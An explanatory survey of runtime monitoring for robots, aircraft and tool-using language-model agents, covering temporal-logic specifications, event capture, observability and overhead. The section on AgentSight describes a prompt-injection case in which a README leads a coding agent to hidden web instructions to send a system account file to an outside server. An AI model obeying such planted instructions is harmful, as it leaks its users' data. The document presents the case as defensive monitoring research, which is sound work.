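# Runtime monitoring of system-wide properties and observability at system boundaries in autonomous systems

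## What runtime monitors watch and where system boundaries lie

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a running system and checks its behavior against stated requirements. Computer scientists call the discipline runtime verification, also known as runtime monitoring, trace analysis or dynamic analysis. It began with ordinary computer programs, and engineers now also apply it to autonomous systems, including vehicles, aircraft, robots, fleets of robots, and software agents in which a language model decides which tools to call, for example to search a mailbox or move money. Much of what these systems do is determined only in operation, by sensor readings, trained models and messages from other machines, so engineers cannot check all of it before release.

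As an example, consider a warehouse where the routes of three delivery robots, A, B and C, cross at a junction that only one robot may occupy at a time. Each robot has a camera detector, a planner and a wheel controller. The detector reports people and obstacles. It is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. The planner picks the route, and the wheel controller turns the route into motor commands. A separate program, the dispatcher, grants entry to the junction.

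### Events, traces and verdicts

An event is a recorded occurrence with a time, a source and a content, such as "robot A entered the junction at 10.0 s". In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues use the word for any observation about a system and stress that somebody has to choose which observations to record. Their running example is a traffic light with the rule that red follows green. If the record also includes pedestrians pressing the button, a button press can occur between green and red, and a carelessly written rule is then violated even though the light worked correctly.

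The execution trace is the sequence of events, or of signal values such as a speed sampled many times a second. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) distinguishes a system's run, which may be infinite, from its execution, the finite part that has happened so far and the only part available to a monitor.

A property is a precise statement that an execution trace either satisfies or violates. Mathematically it is a set, the set of traces that the requirement allows, and checking a trace means asking whether it belongs to the set. An invariant is a property that must hold at every moment of operation. The junction rule is one. Let in_A(t) be 1 if robot A is in the junction at time t and 0 if it is not, and likewise for B and C. The rule is then:

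in_A(t) + in_B(t) + in_C(t) ≤ 1, at every time t.

The trace contains entries and exits, so a monitor has to reconstruct in_A from them. Kannan, Kim and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, describe an operator that takes two events and yields a condition that holds whenever the first has occurred and the second has not occurred since. With this operator, in_A is 1 from "A entered" until "A left". The absence of a report means different things for events and conditions. If the trace contains no entry at 12.0 s, no robot entered then, but if it contains nothing about A at 12.0 s, A is still in its last known state, inside or outside. Both inferences assume that every report arrives.

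A monitor gives a verdict of satisfied, violated or unknown. Leucker and Schallhart explain that two values are too few because a monitor should withhold a definite verdict as long as some continuation of the trace could overturn it, and give one as soon as no continuation could. Suppose the rule is that two robots must never be in the junction at once. Over an open-ended shift, the verdict becomes permanently violated the first time two robots are there together, but an hour without a violation leaves it unknown because one could still occur. The verdict can be satisfied only for a finished stretch, such as from 10.0 s to 20.0 s. In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026) adds that the verdict may also be uncertain because the monitor usually observes only part of what happens. A definite verdict then requires that the property hold on every execution compatible with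 the observed events, or fail on every one.

### One run rather than all of them

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs before release and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It can find errors but cannot prove their absence, a limit that Leucker and Stolz include in their definition of testing in the course slides *Runtime Verification*. Model checking is far more thorough because a program explores every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system and establishes whether all of them satisfy the property. But the result is only as reliable as the model. Leucker notes in an article for ERCIM News that a verified program can still misbehave because of a compiler bug, or because timing and memory in the real environment differ from what the engineers expected. Both methods have greater limitations for robots. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic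 Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judged testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

A runtime monitor checks only the execution that is taking place. It needs no model of the system, and checking one execution is computationally easier than checking all possible ones. Leucker and Schallhart illustrate this with nondeterministic finite automata, a standard mathematical model of machines with finitely many states. Deciding whether all runs are allowed is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether one given run is allowed is NLOGSPACE-complete, which puts it in a strictly smaller class of problems. However, a trace without violations gives no information about executions that did not occur. Leucker and Schallhart suggest that leaving a monitor in the finished product amounts to "testing forever". This is a little generous, because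 a failed bench test only sets work back by an afternoon, whereas a monitor in the warehouse may report a violation that has already taken place among people.

The methods also work together. Suppose a proof of the junction rule assumes that a robot always crosses in under five seconds. Nobody can prove this assumption for a floor with people on it, but a monitor can check it by timing every crossing.

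### From Java programs to software agents

Kannan and colleagues date their Monitoring and Checking project, MaC, to 1997–2002. They had found it difficult to prove safety and security properties of programs in advance, while monitoring looked practical but lacked a formal framework. From earlier work on program checking, they borrowed the idea that verifying a result is often easier than producing it. Their first papers appeared in 1998 and 1999, and they presented a tool for Java programs at the first Workshop on Runtime Verification. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists that workshop as *1st RV@CAV 2001*, held in Paris on 23 July 2001, under the names of Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, who both worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. The workshop became a conference in 2010. Havelund and Rosu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* gave an algorithm that turns a formula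 in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, into a program that checks a trace in time proportional to the trace's length.

Aerospace engineers have used runtime monitoring on board aircraft. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes R2U2, a monitoring framework first designed for a NASA experimental electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. One of its flight rules requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command.

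Learned components made monitoring harder. The MaC designers relied on the programmer, who knew the code, to name the variables whose changes counted as events, but a trained neural network seldom comes with such a list. Schirmer and colleagues treat the network as a black box and propose checking its inputs and outputs, partly by comparison with sensors that engineers already have good reason to trust. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) sets out a programme for autonomous systems in which monitors safeguard language models and language models help with the monitoring. The *Call for Papers* (2026) for RV 2026, the field's main conference, lists both learning-enabled components and language-model agents among its topics, and one of the conference's keynotes was titled "Who Watches the Agents?"

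### A rule that no single robot can check

A property is local if the events of one component are enough to determine whether it holds. For example, "Robot A stays below 1 m/s" is local to A. A system-wide property depends on the joint state of several components or machines. The junction rule shows how much the two kinds of property can differ.

Suppose each robot follows three rules: enter the junction only on a live grant, stop when the detector reports an obstacle, and stay below 1 m/s. The dispatcher must never have two live grants at once. Robot A enters at 10.0 s on a grant that runs until 15.0 s. At 12.0 s its detector reports a person, so A stops, and it is still standing in the junction when the grant expires. The dispatcher now has no live grant, so it issues one to robot B. A rack hides A from B's camera, and B enters at 15.4 s. Two robots are now in the junction, although the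 robots and the dispatcher have all followed their rules. The flaw is the assumption that five seconds is long enough to cross, which no component checks.

A monitor that reads only robot A's trace could not have detected that both robots were in the junction, because that trace is the same whether B entered or waited. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) study such cross-machine conditions in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, using a surveillance swarm of robots whose plans come from a language model. Two robots in the junction is an example of what they call a threshold condition, in which at least m distinct machines meet some test within a time window; here m is 2. They also study totals, where the sum over all machines exceeds a budget, and chains, where steps on different machines occur in a prescribed order.

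Whether a property is local depends on where one draws the component's boundary. Schirmer and colleagues rank aircraft properties on five levels, from lowest to highest: item, system, aircraft, mission, and operation. A check that the laser scanner produces a value every second concerns a single item, while a comparison of several position sensors is a system-level check. At the operation level, a typical rule confines the aircraft to a permitted area. Safety at one level does not guarantee safety at another, in either direction. A drone that fails and falls about once in a thousand hours is unsafe as an aircraft, but the operation may still be safe if the drone flies only over unpopulated land. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that because safety belongs to the system as a whole, the rules for a monitor have to come from requirements and hazard analysis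 at that level.

In software agents, the same gap appears across a sequence of actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful sequences of tool calls that are each ordinary on their own. A bank transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion can be dangerous because nobody approved it. A filter that inspects one call at a time doesn't have access to this information.

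### Four kinds of boundary

To determine whether a system-wide property holds, engineers look for events at system boundaries, the places where information or control passes between components, machines, organisations or the physical world. Observability is how well they can infer what happens inside a system from what they can record outside it.

Inside a robot, boundaries lie between components, such as where the detector passes its obstacle list to the planner, or the planner passes a route to the wheel controller. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, placed a monitor at this kind of boundary in a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Separate software packages control driving and arm movement, both on the common robot platform ROS 2. The safety rule involves both packages because the robot may drive only when its arm is in a safe position. The monitor intercepts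 requests to each package and rejects those to drive while the arm is extended or to start new arm movements while the robot drives. This required no changes to either package.

Monitoring the separation between aircraft requires data sent from one aircraft to another. The minimum horizontal distance is typically 5 nautical miles. Goodloe's monitor evaluates a formula whose inputs are the relative position of two aircraft and their relative velocity after a planned manoeuvre. Neither input can be computed from one aircraft's data alone. The monitor gets the manoeuvre from its own aircraft's software and that aircraft's position from onboard sensors, and it relies on the other aircraft's broadcasts for the rest.

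The same flights cross a boundary between organisations, because air-traffic services on the ground set arrival times that the aircraft must meet. Such boundaries usually come with a contract. Under the definition that Leucker and Schallhart adopt, a contract includes the penalties for failing to perform, so a party that misses an obligation but pays the agreed penalty has not broken the contract. A monitor that checks for breaches must therefore track payments as well as performance. In the warehouse, each grant would cross such a boundary if the building's owner ran the dispatcher and a delivery firm ran the robots.

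The last boundary is between software and the physical world. Schirmer and colleagues give the rule that when the software commands a climb, altitude must increase within three seconds. A monitor checks this by comparing the command with a measurement of its effect. Similarly, a wheel sensor reading of zero is better evidence that robot A has stopped than a log entry that its controller applied the brakes, although on a wet floor the robot may still be sliding.

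An agent's tool calls can lie on any of these boundaries. For example, a transfer goes to another organisation, and a call that unlocks a door acts on the physical world. In their study of tool-using agents, Kekatos and colleagues monitor a trace consisting of the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and the results, but not the model's internal reasoning.

### Detecting, explaining and preventing

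People use "monitoring" for three different jobs. One is detection, which means establishing that a violation occurred. Leucker and Schallhart restrict runtime verification proper to detection. For example, the junction monitor reports a violation at 15.4 s, and both robots continue.

Explaining an alarm means finding its cause, which the alarm rarely identifies. Either a stalled robot or a faulty exit sensor could have produced the junction alarm. Leucker and Schallhart assign diagnosis to a separate layer, which collects verdicts from several monitors and may look for a smallest set of components whose failure would explain them. That search would mislead in the junction case, because no component failed. Bollig works through small systems in which the error itself cannot be observed. An observer can eventually infer such an error if it always leads to a visible change, though the wait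 may be arbitrarily long. The observer cannot distinguish faulty from healthy executions that look the same from outside.

To prevent harm, a monitor must act before it occurs. Kannan and colleagues recognized early that alarms are not enough for this, because human operators may respond too slowly or lack the knowledge or access to intervene. The monitor must check B's request to enter the junction and be able to refuse it, since a report that B has entered comes too late. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found the same distinction in ROS 2. Their monitor can reject a goal before the robot's software accepts it, but afterward it has to send a cancellation. Merely blocking the progress messages would leave the robot moving while the program that gave the order received no news of it. For software agents, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which adds each proposed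 tool call to the trace and checks the result before the call runs. If the rules require the user to log in first, for example, Agent-C detects a call proposed before login. When a robot is already rolling into the junction, a monitor can no longer check the action before it starts. Engineers then use runtime assurance, in which a monitor can replace an unverified controller's commands with those of a simpler one that they trust.

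## Capturing events at system boundaries

To check the junction rule, a monitor needs to know when each robot enters and leaves. Engineers can get this information from several places in robot A: the lines to its sensors and motors, the network between its computers, the messages between its programs, and the calls those programs make to the operating system. Only some events are visible at each place, so the choice of place determines which violations the monitor can detect.

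### Sensor lines, buses and messages

Sensor and actuator lines are closest to the physical world. The line from a wheel sensor carries pulses that no program has filtered yet, but the pulses don't show why the wheel turned. Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, monitored the inputs and outputs of a car's emergency-braking controller, using a simulated car. Their monitor runs on a separate programmable chip so that it does not interfere with the controller.

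In a car, many control units share a CAN bus, a cable on which every unit can read every message, or frame. *Guardauto* (2020) describes a protection system for self-driving cars that records each frame's identifier and time, then examines how often frames occur and in what order. Normal traffic is highly regular, so a sudden flood of one identifier stands out. Frames with low identifiers have priority, so a flood of them can keep other units from transmitting. A monitor on a car or aircraft data bus needs no access to any unit's software, but it misses whatever a unit computes and does not transmit.

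In robots that run on ROS 2, programs publish messages on named topics, and other programs subscribe to those topics. The easiest way to monitor a topic is to subscribe to it. Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) point out in *ros2_tracing* that such recorders capture only data published as messages. If a robot's planner considers three routes and publishes one, the recording will not include the other two.

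A recorder that subscribes to a topic may not receive the same messages as the robot's own programs. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *ros2probe* that the publisher sends each subscriber a separate copy, and the network can lose one copy and deliver another. When they made a link drop 10% of its packets, the standard recorder and the real subscriber lost similar shares of the messages, but only 9% of the messages the subscriber missed were also missing from the recording. Their tool copies packets as they arrive at the subscriber's computer, and it identified every loss correctly. This passive method still misses data that programs on one computer exchange through shared memory, which never crosses a network interface. It also captures nothing from a topic without subscribers, which produces no traffic even while a camera driver keeps publishing to it.

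### AgentSight and the operating system

The framework that runs a software agent is an obvious source of events, since it can log prompts, responses and tool calls. However, its log might show that the agent executed a script but not what the script did. The operating system handles every file the script opens, but has no record of the request that led to the script being run.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both an agent's exchanges with its language model and its actions on the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel. Some of AgentSight's probes attach to the encryption library and copy the exchanges in plain text. Others record when the agent starts a program, opens a file or connects to a server. AgentSight then links a model response to the actions that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds,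 using the family tree of processes and any file names, addresses or commands that appear in both. An older mechanism, ptrace, can also inspect system calls, but *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) notes that constant switching between the kernel and an outside monitor slows it down.

In one test, a README file led a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions to send a system account file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, which covered the whole sequence from web page to upload. A second language model read the 37 events and rated the sequence a likely attack.

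No system action can avoid the kernel, so Zheng and colleagues call this coverage comprehensive, but AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes a scheduled job and exits. An hour later the system's scheduler runs the job, outside both the process tree and the time window. AgentLoupe labels the files an agent writes so that it can link later actions to the original exchange. Kernel probes also cannot read memory that only a third-party device driver manages, according to *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026). A neural network's intermediate values on a graphics card may well be in such memory.

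### When outputs determine the state

Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from the known commands and its outputs over some period.

Suppose robot A drives along a straight aisle at a constant speed. Its state consists of its position p and speed v, and a sensor gives a reading every T seconds:

p(k+1) = p(k) + T·v(k), and v(k+1) = v(k).

If the sensor measures position, the system is observable, because the speed is the difference between two successive readings divided by the time T between them. If the sensor measures only speed, the system is not observable. A robot that starts at 0 m and one that starts at 5 m, both moving at 0.8 m/s, produce the same readings for as long as they drive. If the junction begins at 6 m, the robot that starts at 5 m reaches it after 1.25 s and the other after 7.5 s, but no analysis of the readings can distinguish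 them.

If a linear system's update is a matrix A and its measurement is a row C, the system is observable exactly when the rows C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n, where n is the number of state variables. The robot has two state variables, position and speed, so n is 2. Measuring position gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, T), which have rank 2. Measuring only speed gives (0, 1) twice, which has rank 1, so the robot needs another measurement, such as a single position reading from a floor marker.

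A monitor can sometimes work without the full state. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) treat a patrol robot's navigation software as a black box. Their monitor reads the robot's position and, if available, its velocity commands. Each area has an uncertainty score that rises while the robot is elsewhere and falls while the robot observes it. The exact rate is unknown, so the monitor assumes the worst case. In their worked example, the score rises by at most 15% a second and must stay at or below 4, so an area with a score of 1 could exceed the limit after ten seconds without a visit. They calculate in advance which combinations of position, speed and score are safe, and checking the current combination against these results takes about 0.03 ms.

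### Margins for sensor error

Suppose A must wait behind a line at 10.0 m and its position sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m. If the sensor reads 9.95 m, the true position could be anywhere between 9.85 and 10.05 m, so A may have crossed the line. A monitor can guarantee that A is behind the line only if it rejects every reading above 9.9 m.

ModelPlex is a method for deriving monitors from mathematical safety proofs. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend it to sensors with a known maximum error. Let ŷ be the reading, y the true value, Δ the maximum error and J the condition that the controller has to preserve. They require that

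J(y) holds for every y between ŷ − Δ and ŷ + Δ.

They call this a contraction, and it shrinks the permitted region by the size of the error. J must also be stricter than the safety rule so that the monitor reacts in time. For example, if the rule requires two cars to stay a foot apart, J requires enough distance to stop at the current speed.

Before release, engineers prove that if J holds for every possible true value now, it will still hold after the next control step, as long as the machine and its surroundings behave as the model predicts. During operation, the monitor tests that last condition by checking whether some true value near the previous reading could have led, under the model, to some true value near the new one. If so, and if J held before, the proof guarantees that J still holds. Mitsch and Platzer treat motor errors similarly. When wheels slip, the monitor checks whether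 an amount of slip within the allowed range would explain the movement.

A monitor that compares only neighboring readings can miss slow drift. Suppose another vehicle travels at a constant speed, the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m/s, and successive readings are 0.46, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.70 m/s. Each differs from the last by 0.08, well within the 0.2 that sensor error could explain. But the true speed can be at most 0.56 given the first reading and must be at least 0.60 given the last. Mitsch and Platzer therefore carry forward the range of speeds consistent with all readings so far. After three readings that range is 0.52 to 0.56, which allows a fourth reading of at most 0.66, so the monitor raises an alarm at 0.70.

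All of this assumes that the sensor never errs by more than Δ. No useful Δ exists for a camera detector that sometimes misses a person altogether. The guarantee also covers safety, not whether the monitor judges every step correctly. Mitsch and Platzer simulated an aircraft, a water tank and a train, and their monitors classified every step correctly with perfect sensors but misjudged some steps when random sensor error was added.

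### Timestamps and the gaps between samples

The time attached to an event may be when it happened, when a program reported it, or when the monitor received it. Yu and colleagues use the time a packet reaches the observing computer, which can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose B enters the junction at 15.4 s and A leaves at 15.5 s, so both are inside for 0.1 s. If B's report takes 0.3 s to arrive and A's takes 0.05 s, the monitor records A leaving at 15.55 s and B entering at 15.7 s, and it misses the violation. A message can instead carry the time it was created, but comparing times from two robots then requires their clocks to agree.

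Timestamps from inside a program can also explain a delay that an outside observer only detects. Bédard and colleagues traced a driving program whose timer should have fired every 100 ms, but one interval lasted 107.8 ms. They combined the program's trace with the operating system's and found that the program had waited 9.9 ms for a free processor.

A monitor that takes samples can also miss a violation that begins and ends between two of them. If it checks the junction every 0.1 s, it may miss an overlap of 0.06 s. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) names observability during the time intervals of interest as a key concern for runtime verification. The simplest solution here is to record each junction entry and exit as an event when it occurs.

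For continuous quantities such as speed, a safety margin can account for changes between samples. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a patent on ModelPlex, assumes a maximum time between checks. Before each command takes effect, a prediction monitor accounts for the worst that could happen before the next check, including limited departures from the model. If robot A can gain at most 0.2 m/s between samples, a true speed below 0.8 m/s guarantees that it will stay below 1 m/s until the next sample. The measured speed must be lower still to allow for sensor error.

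Sampling can also change a rule's meaning. Gautham and colleagues wanted to flag any change in relative velocity of more than 10 m/s within one second. With samples every 0.1 s, they turned this into a limit of 1 m/s per sample. The new rule is stricter, because a single jump of 1.5 m/s violates it but is well below the original limit.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring often uses the same processors and network links as the system under observation. The method with the lowest overhead in these studies is to place small recording instructions, called tracepoints, inside the software. Each tracepoint in Bédard and colleagues' framework takes about 158 nanoseconds. With all tracepoints enabled, ROS 2 messages arrived 0.0033 ms later on average. But this method requires someone to modify the software and decide in advance what to record.

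Waiting for a verdict adds far more delay. The monitor that Paltrinieri and Ferrando placed between robot programs holds each message until a separate checker approves it. In their speed test, it made tasks take 6.5 times as long at the median, and in the largest test, the time for 400 tasks rose from 0.88 to 8.77 seconds. These tasks only computed short number sequences, so most of the work was communication. In the simplest setup, the monitor added about 5 to 8 ms per task, which would hardly matter for a robot that drives for half a minute. But the delay grows with the number and size of messages, and a long drive can produce many progress reports. The test checker also approved every message without evaluating a property, which a real checker would have to do.

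An additional subscriber uses bandwidth, even though no other component has to wait for it. If a publisher sends f messages of size s per second, the extra copy adds at least s·f to the traffic. Yu and colleagues tested this with a simulated self-driving workload of about 830 megabits per second on a link that could carry about 940. Measuring the message rate of a single large topic added 435 megabits per second, and the real subscriber lost 38.5% of its messages. Recording every topic raised the loss to 75.5%. Passive capture caused no loss and used less computing power. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer common in hobby and research robots, measuring a topic with 1,000 messages a second took 42% of processor capacity with the standard tool and 7.3% with passive capture. The standard tools also caused no loss on a wired link with spare capacity, so an engineer who tests only on such a link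 could easily miss the problem.

Sampling more often also adds overhead. *ROSGuard* (2025) reports that overhead is low when a ROS 2 program reads the processor's activity counters at intervals of 500 microseconds or longer, and notes that reading the counters from outside the program avoids it.

For software agents, Zheng and colleagues measured how much longer Claude Code, a coding agent, took with AgentSight running. The average was 2.9%. Bao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a different machine with a newer version of the agent, and tested AgentLoupe as well:

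| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Each figure comes from only three or five runs, and an agent may take a different number of steps each time, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger gap in the compiling task is more informative. Compiling makes many system calls, and AgentLoupe has to pass its labels along at each relevant one. With labeling switched off, its overhead on this task was close to zero.

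### Interface contracts

An interface contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs in return. Suppose A's detector guarantees the planner a new obstacle list every 0.1 s, with distances accurate to within 0.2 m. The planner assumes this and guarantees a route that stays at least 0.5 m from every listed obstacle. A monitor that reads both the list and the route can then identify which component broke the contract. The detector broke it if the list is late, and the planner broke it if the list meets its terms but the route passes 0.3 m from a listed obstacle. If a late list leads to a bad route, the planner has not broken its guarantee, which applied only to lists that arrived on time. To check the accuracy of the distances, the monitor needs an independent measurement in addition to these messages.

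Gautham and colleagues put a monitor on each side of their braking controller. A data monitor checks whether the incoming speeds and distances are plausible, and a functional monitor checks whether the controller responds to them as specified. When the researchers inserted two false velocity readings, the controller compensated and the simulated car avoided a collision, but the data monitor still detected the false readings. Neither monitor can replace the other, because a controller can brake correctly for a false distance or ignore a correct one.

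Contracts help only with terms that somebody has written down. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's simulation, neither the driving software nor the arm software had a rule about the other, so without the monitor the robot opened its gripper on the way and dropped the box it was carrying. At the junction, no term required a robot to leave before its grant expired. With that term, a monitor would have reported a breach at 15.0 s, 0.4 s before B entered. A would have broken the contract even though it was right to stop for the person.

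A written contract can also go out of date. *Detecting Architectural Erosion using Runtime Verification* (2019) describes a check of a car's battery management system against its specified design. In the design, one signal traveled through a dedicated connector, but engineers had since moved it to the CAN bus, a change discovered from the logs. A monitor attached to the old connector would have missed the signal.

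## Turning a safety requirement into a monitor

A computer can check a requirement only if it is written precisely, and writing it that way usually exposes decisions that the English sentence left open. For example, a new rule for the warehouse might be that a robot enters the junction only if entry was granted in the previous 2 seconds. The rule has a time limit because the dispatcher offers the junction to another robot when a grant goes unused for that long.

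### From an English sentence to a verdict

The sentence does not state whether a grant to A entitles B to enter. Surely it should not, so the formula has to name the robot. An entry exactly 2 seconds after the grant is another open case, and here it counts as allowed. Nor does the sentence forbid a robot to enter twice on one grant. The formula for robot A is:

G (enter_A → O[0,2] grant_A)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if ... then", and O[0,2] means "at least once in the last 2 seconds". The formulas for robots B and C are the same except for the robot's letter.

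NASA (2023) describes FRET, a tool that helps engineers with this step by letting them write requirements in restricted English, with slots for the condition, component, timing and response. In one example, when the airspeed drops below 100 m/s, the autopilot must bring it back above 100 m/s in less than 10 seconds. FRET turns such requirements into formulas about the past, and a second tool, Ogma, turns the formulas into monitors.

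To check the junction formula, the monitor needs only each robot's latest grant, because if that grant is too old, all earlier ones are too. It therefore stores one timestamp per robot, three in all, however long the shift lasts. When a robot enters, the monitor subtracts the stored time from the current time, which assumes that the machines' clocks agree. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call the time since an event last occurred its event-recording clock, which has no value until the event first occurs. The monitor reports a violation if the elapsed time exceeds 2 seconds or if the robot has never had a grant.

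| Time | Event | Age of that robot's last grant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | Dispatcher grants entry to A | 0 s | unknown |
| 11.5 s | A enters | 1.5 s | unknown |
| 14.0 s | A leaves | 4.0 s | unknown |
| 14.2 s | Dispatcher grants entry to B | 0 s | unknown |
| 16.3 s | Dispatcher grants entry to A | 0 s | unknown |
| 16.5 s | B enters | 2.3 s | violated |

A's old grant at 14.0 s does not violate the rule, because the rule restricts only entries. B waited too long, the dispatcher gave the junction to A, and B entered anyway. A monitor that stored only the time of the latest grant to any robot would have calculated a grant age of 0.2 s and missed the violation.

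### Linear temporal logic and unfinished runs

The formula is written in an extension of linear temporal logic, or LTL, which treats an execution as one line of successive moments. Basic LTL expresses order but not clock time. Besides G, its operators are X p (p holds at the next moment), F p (p holds now or at some later moment) and p U q (p holds until q does, and q does eventually hold). O and the time limit [0,2] are additions. Schirmer and colleagues give an aviation example, in which nobody may send a dangerous command until the aircraft has reached 200 meters:

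¬dangerous_command U (altitude ≥ 200)

LTL formulas describe infinite executions, so Bauer and colleagues use the three verdicts from the first section to evaluate unfinished ones. A verdict becomes definite only when every possible continuation would give the same result. A dangerous command at 150 meters therefore permanently violates the altitude rule, and reaching 200 meters without such a command permanently satisfies it. The new junction rule, like the earlier one, can be permanently violated but never permanently satisfied.

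Bauer and colleagues also give a procedure that converts any LTL formula into a finite-state machine that reads the trace step by step and outputs one of the three verdicts. The machine is the smallest deterministic one that can do this, and it reaches a final verdict at the first step where the trace determines one. Some earlier methods did not guarantee this, and their verdicts could depend on how a formula was written. For example, "always p" and "always (p or eventually false)" allow exactly the same executions, but a monitor built from the second might never report a violation.

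### Properties that watching cannot decide

Some rules are clear, but a monitor can never reach a verdict on them. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A request that has waited an hour may still be granted, and even if it is, a later request may never be. Every trace can therefore continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it, so the verdict stays unknown however long the monitor runs. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" when no continuation can lead to a definite verdict, which for this rule is true of every trace, including the empty one.

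Adding a deadline fixes this. If the grant must come within 5 seconds, the monitor can report a violation once 5 seconds pass without one. For metric temporal logic (LTL with time limits), Amara and colleagues give a test, with proof, that an engineer can apply to the formula itself. The engineer first rewrites all temporal operators using U ("until"), then counts the negations around each U that has no time limit. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every violation, and if all are even, it can detect every satisfaction.

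"Always p" is short for ¬(true U ¬p), so its U is inside one negation. In the request rule with the deadline, this is the only U without a time limit, so violations are detectable. Without the deadline, the "eventually" adds another U without a time limit, inside an even number of negations. The test is then inconclusive because one U is inside an odd number of negations and the other is inside an even number.

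Researchers use the word "monitorable" in two senses. Bauer and colleagues require only that a definite verdict always remain possible, while Amara and colleagues require a monitor that detects either all violations or all satisfactions. Suppose a robot must stand or creep until it gets a grant, unless it stands still forever. The rule is monitorable in the first sense, because getting a grant would satisfy it and driving off without one would violate it. But a robot that creeps forever without a grant breaks the rule and never triggers an alarm. The stricter sense is more useful for safety work, because an engineer needs to know which violations a monitor can miss.

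Monitoring several runs can make more requirements checkable. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb consider rules about what a system could do in a given state, such as "a server that can receive a query cannot also close the connection". One run shows only one choice, but two runs from the same starting state, one that begins by receiving and one that begins by closing, prove a violation. For choices later in a run, the method needs assurance that both runs had reached equivalent states, which is hard to get on a busy warehouse floor.

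### Numerical margins

An LTL verdict is the same whether a robot breaks a distance rule by a centimeter or a meter. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities. Its numerical version also gives the margin, called robustness, by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula.

Suppose A must stay at least 1.5 m from people, and three successive readings are 2.1, 1.8 and 1.6 m. The margin of each reading is its distance above 1.5 m, and "always" takes the smallest:

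margin = min(2.1 − 1.5, 1.8 − 1.5, 1.6 − 1.5) = 0.1 m.

A fourth reading of 1.4 m would lower the margin to −0.1 m, and a negative margin means that A has violated the rule. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

The margin has to cover the sensor's error, so 0.1 m is enough only if every reading is accurate to within 0.1 m. The run is also unfinished, and later readings can lower the margin of an "always" rule but not raise it. Still, the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 m gives a warning that a yes-or-no verdict would not.

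Margins are harder to interpret when a formula combines different quantities. If A has 0.1 m to spare on distance and 0.3 m/s on speed, the distance margin is the smaller number. If distance is measured in centimeters instead, its margin becomes 10, and speed appears to be the tighter constraint. Engineers therefore have to choose scales that make the numbers comparable.

Carmakers also use margins before release. Schirmer and colleagues describe a program at Toyota that uses them to search for failures in simulation. If a higher cruising speed lowers the margin of a safe-distance rule, the program keeps raising the speed until the margin turns negative. With a slight change, the same search finds the highest speed at which the rule still holds.

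### RTLola, Copilot and R2U2

Many monitors have to calculate a value before they can check it, and stream-based languages are built for this. In RTLola, sensor data arrive as input streams, equations turn them into output streams, and an alarm is raised when a condition called a trigger is met. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a monitor for a drone near an obstacle. One stream uses the drone's position to calculate its distance from the obstacle. Another compares that distance with the previous one to check whether the drone is getting closer. The trigger fires if the drone is approaching and too near.

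RTLola's compiler works out the memory requirement in advance. It builds a graph of which streams use which others, and how many steps back. The largest look-back at a stream is the number of old values of that stream the monitor must keep. The drone monitor's only look-back is one step, at the distance, so it keeps one old value. The graph also exposes specifications that make no sense, such as s = t + 1 together with t = s. The compiler rejects any loop in which a stream depends on its own current value, but it accepts a running total, which depends on its own previous value.

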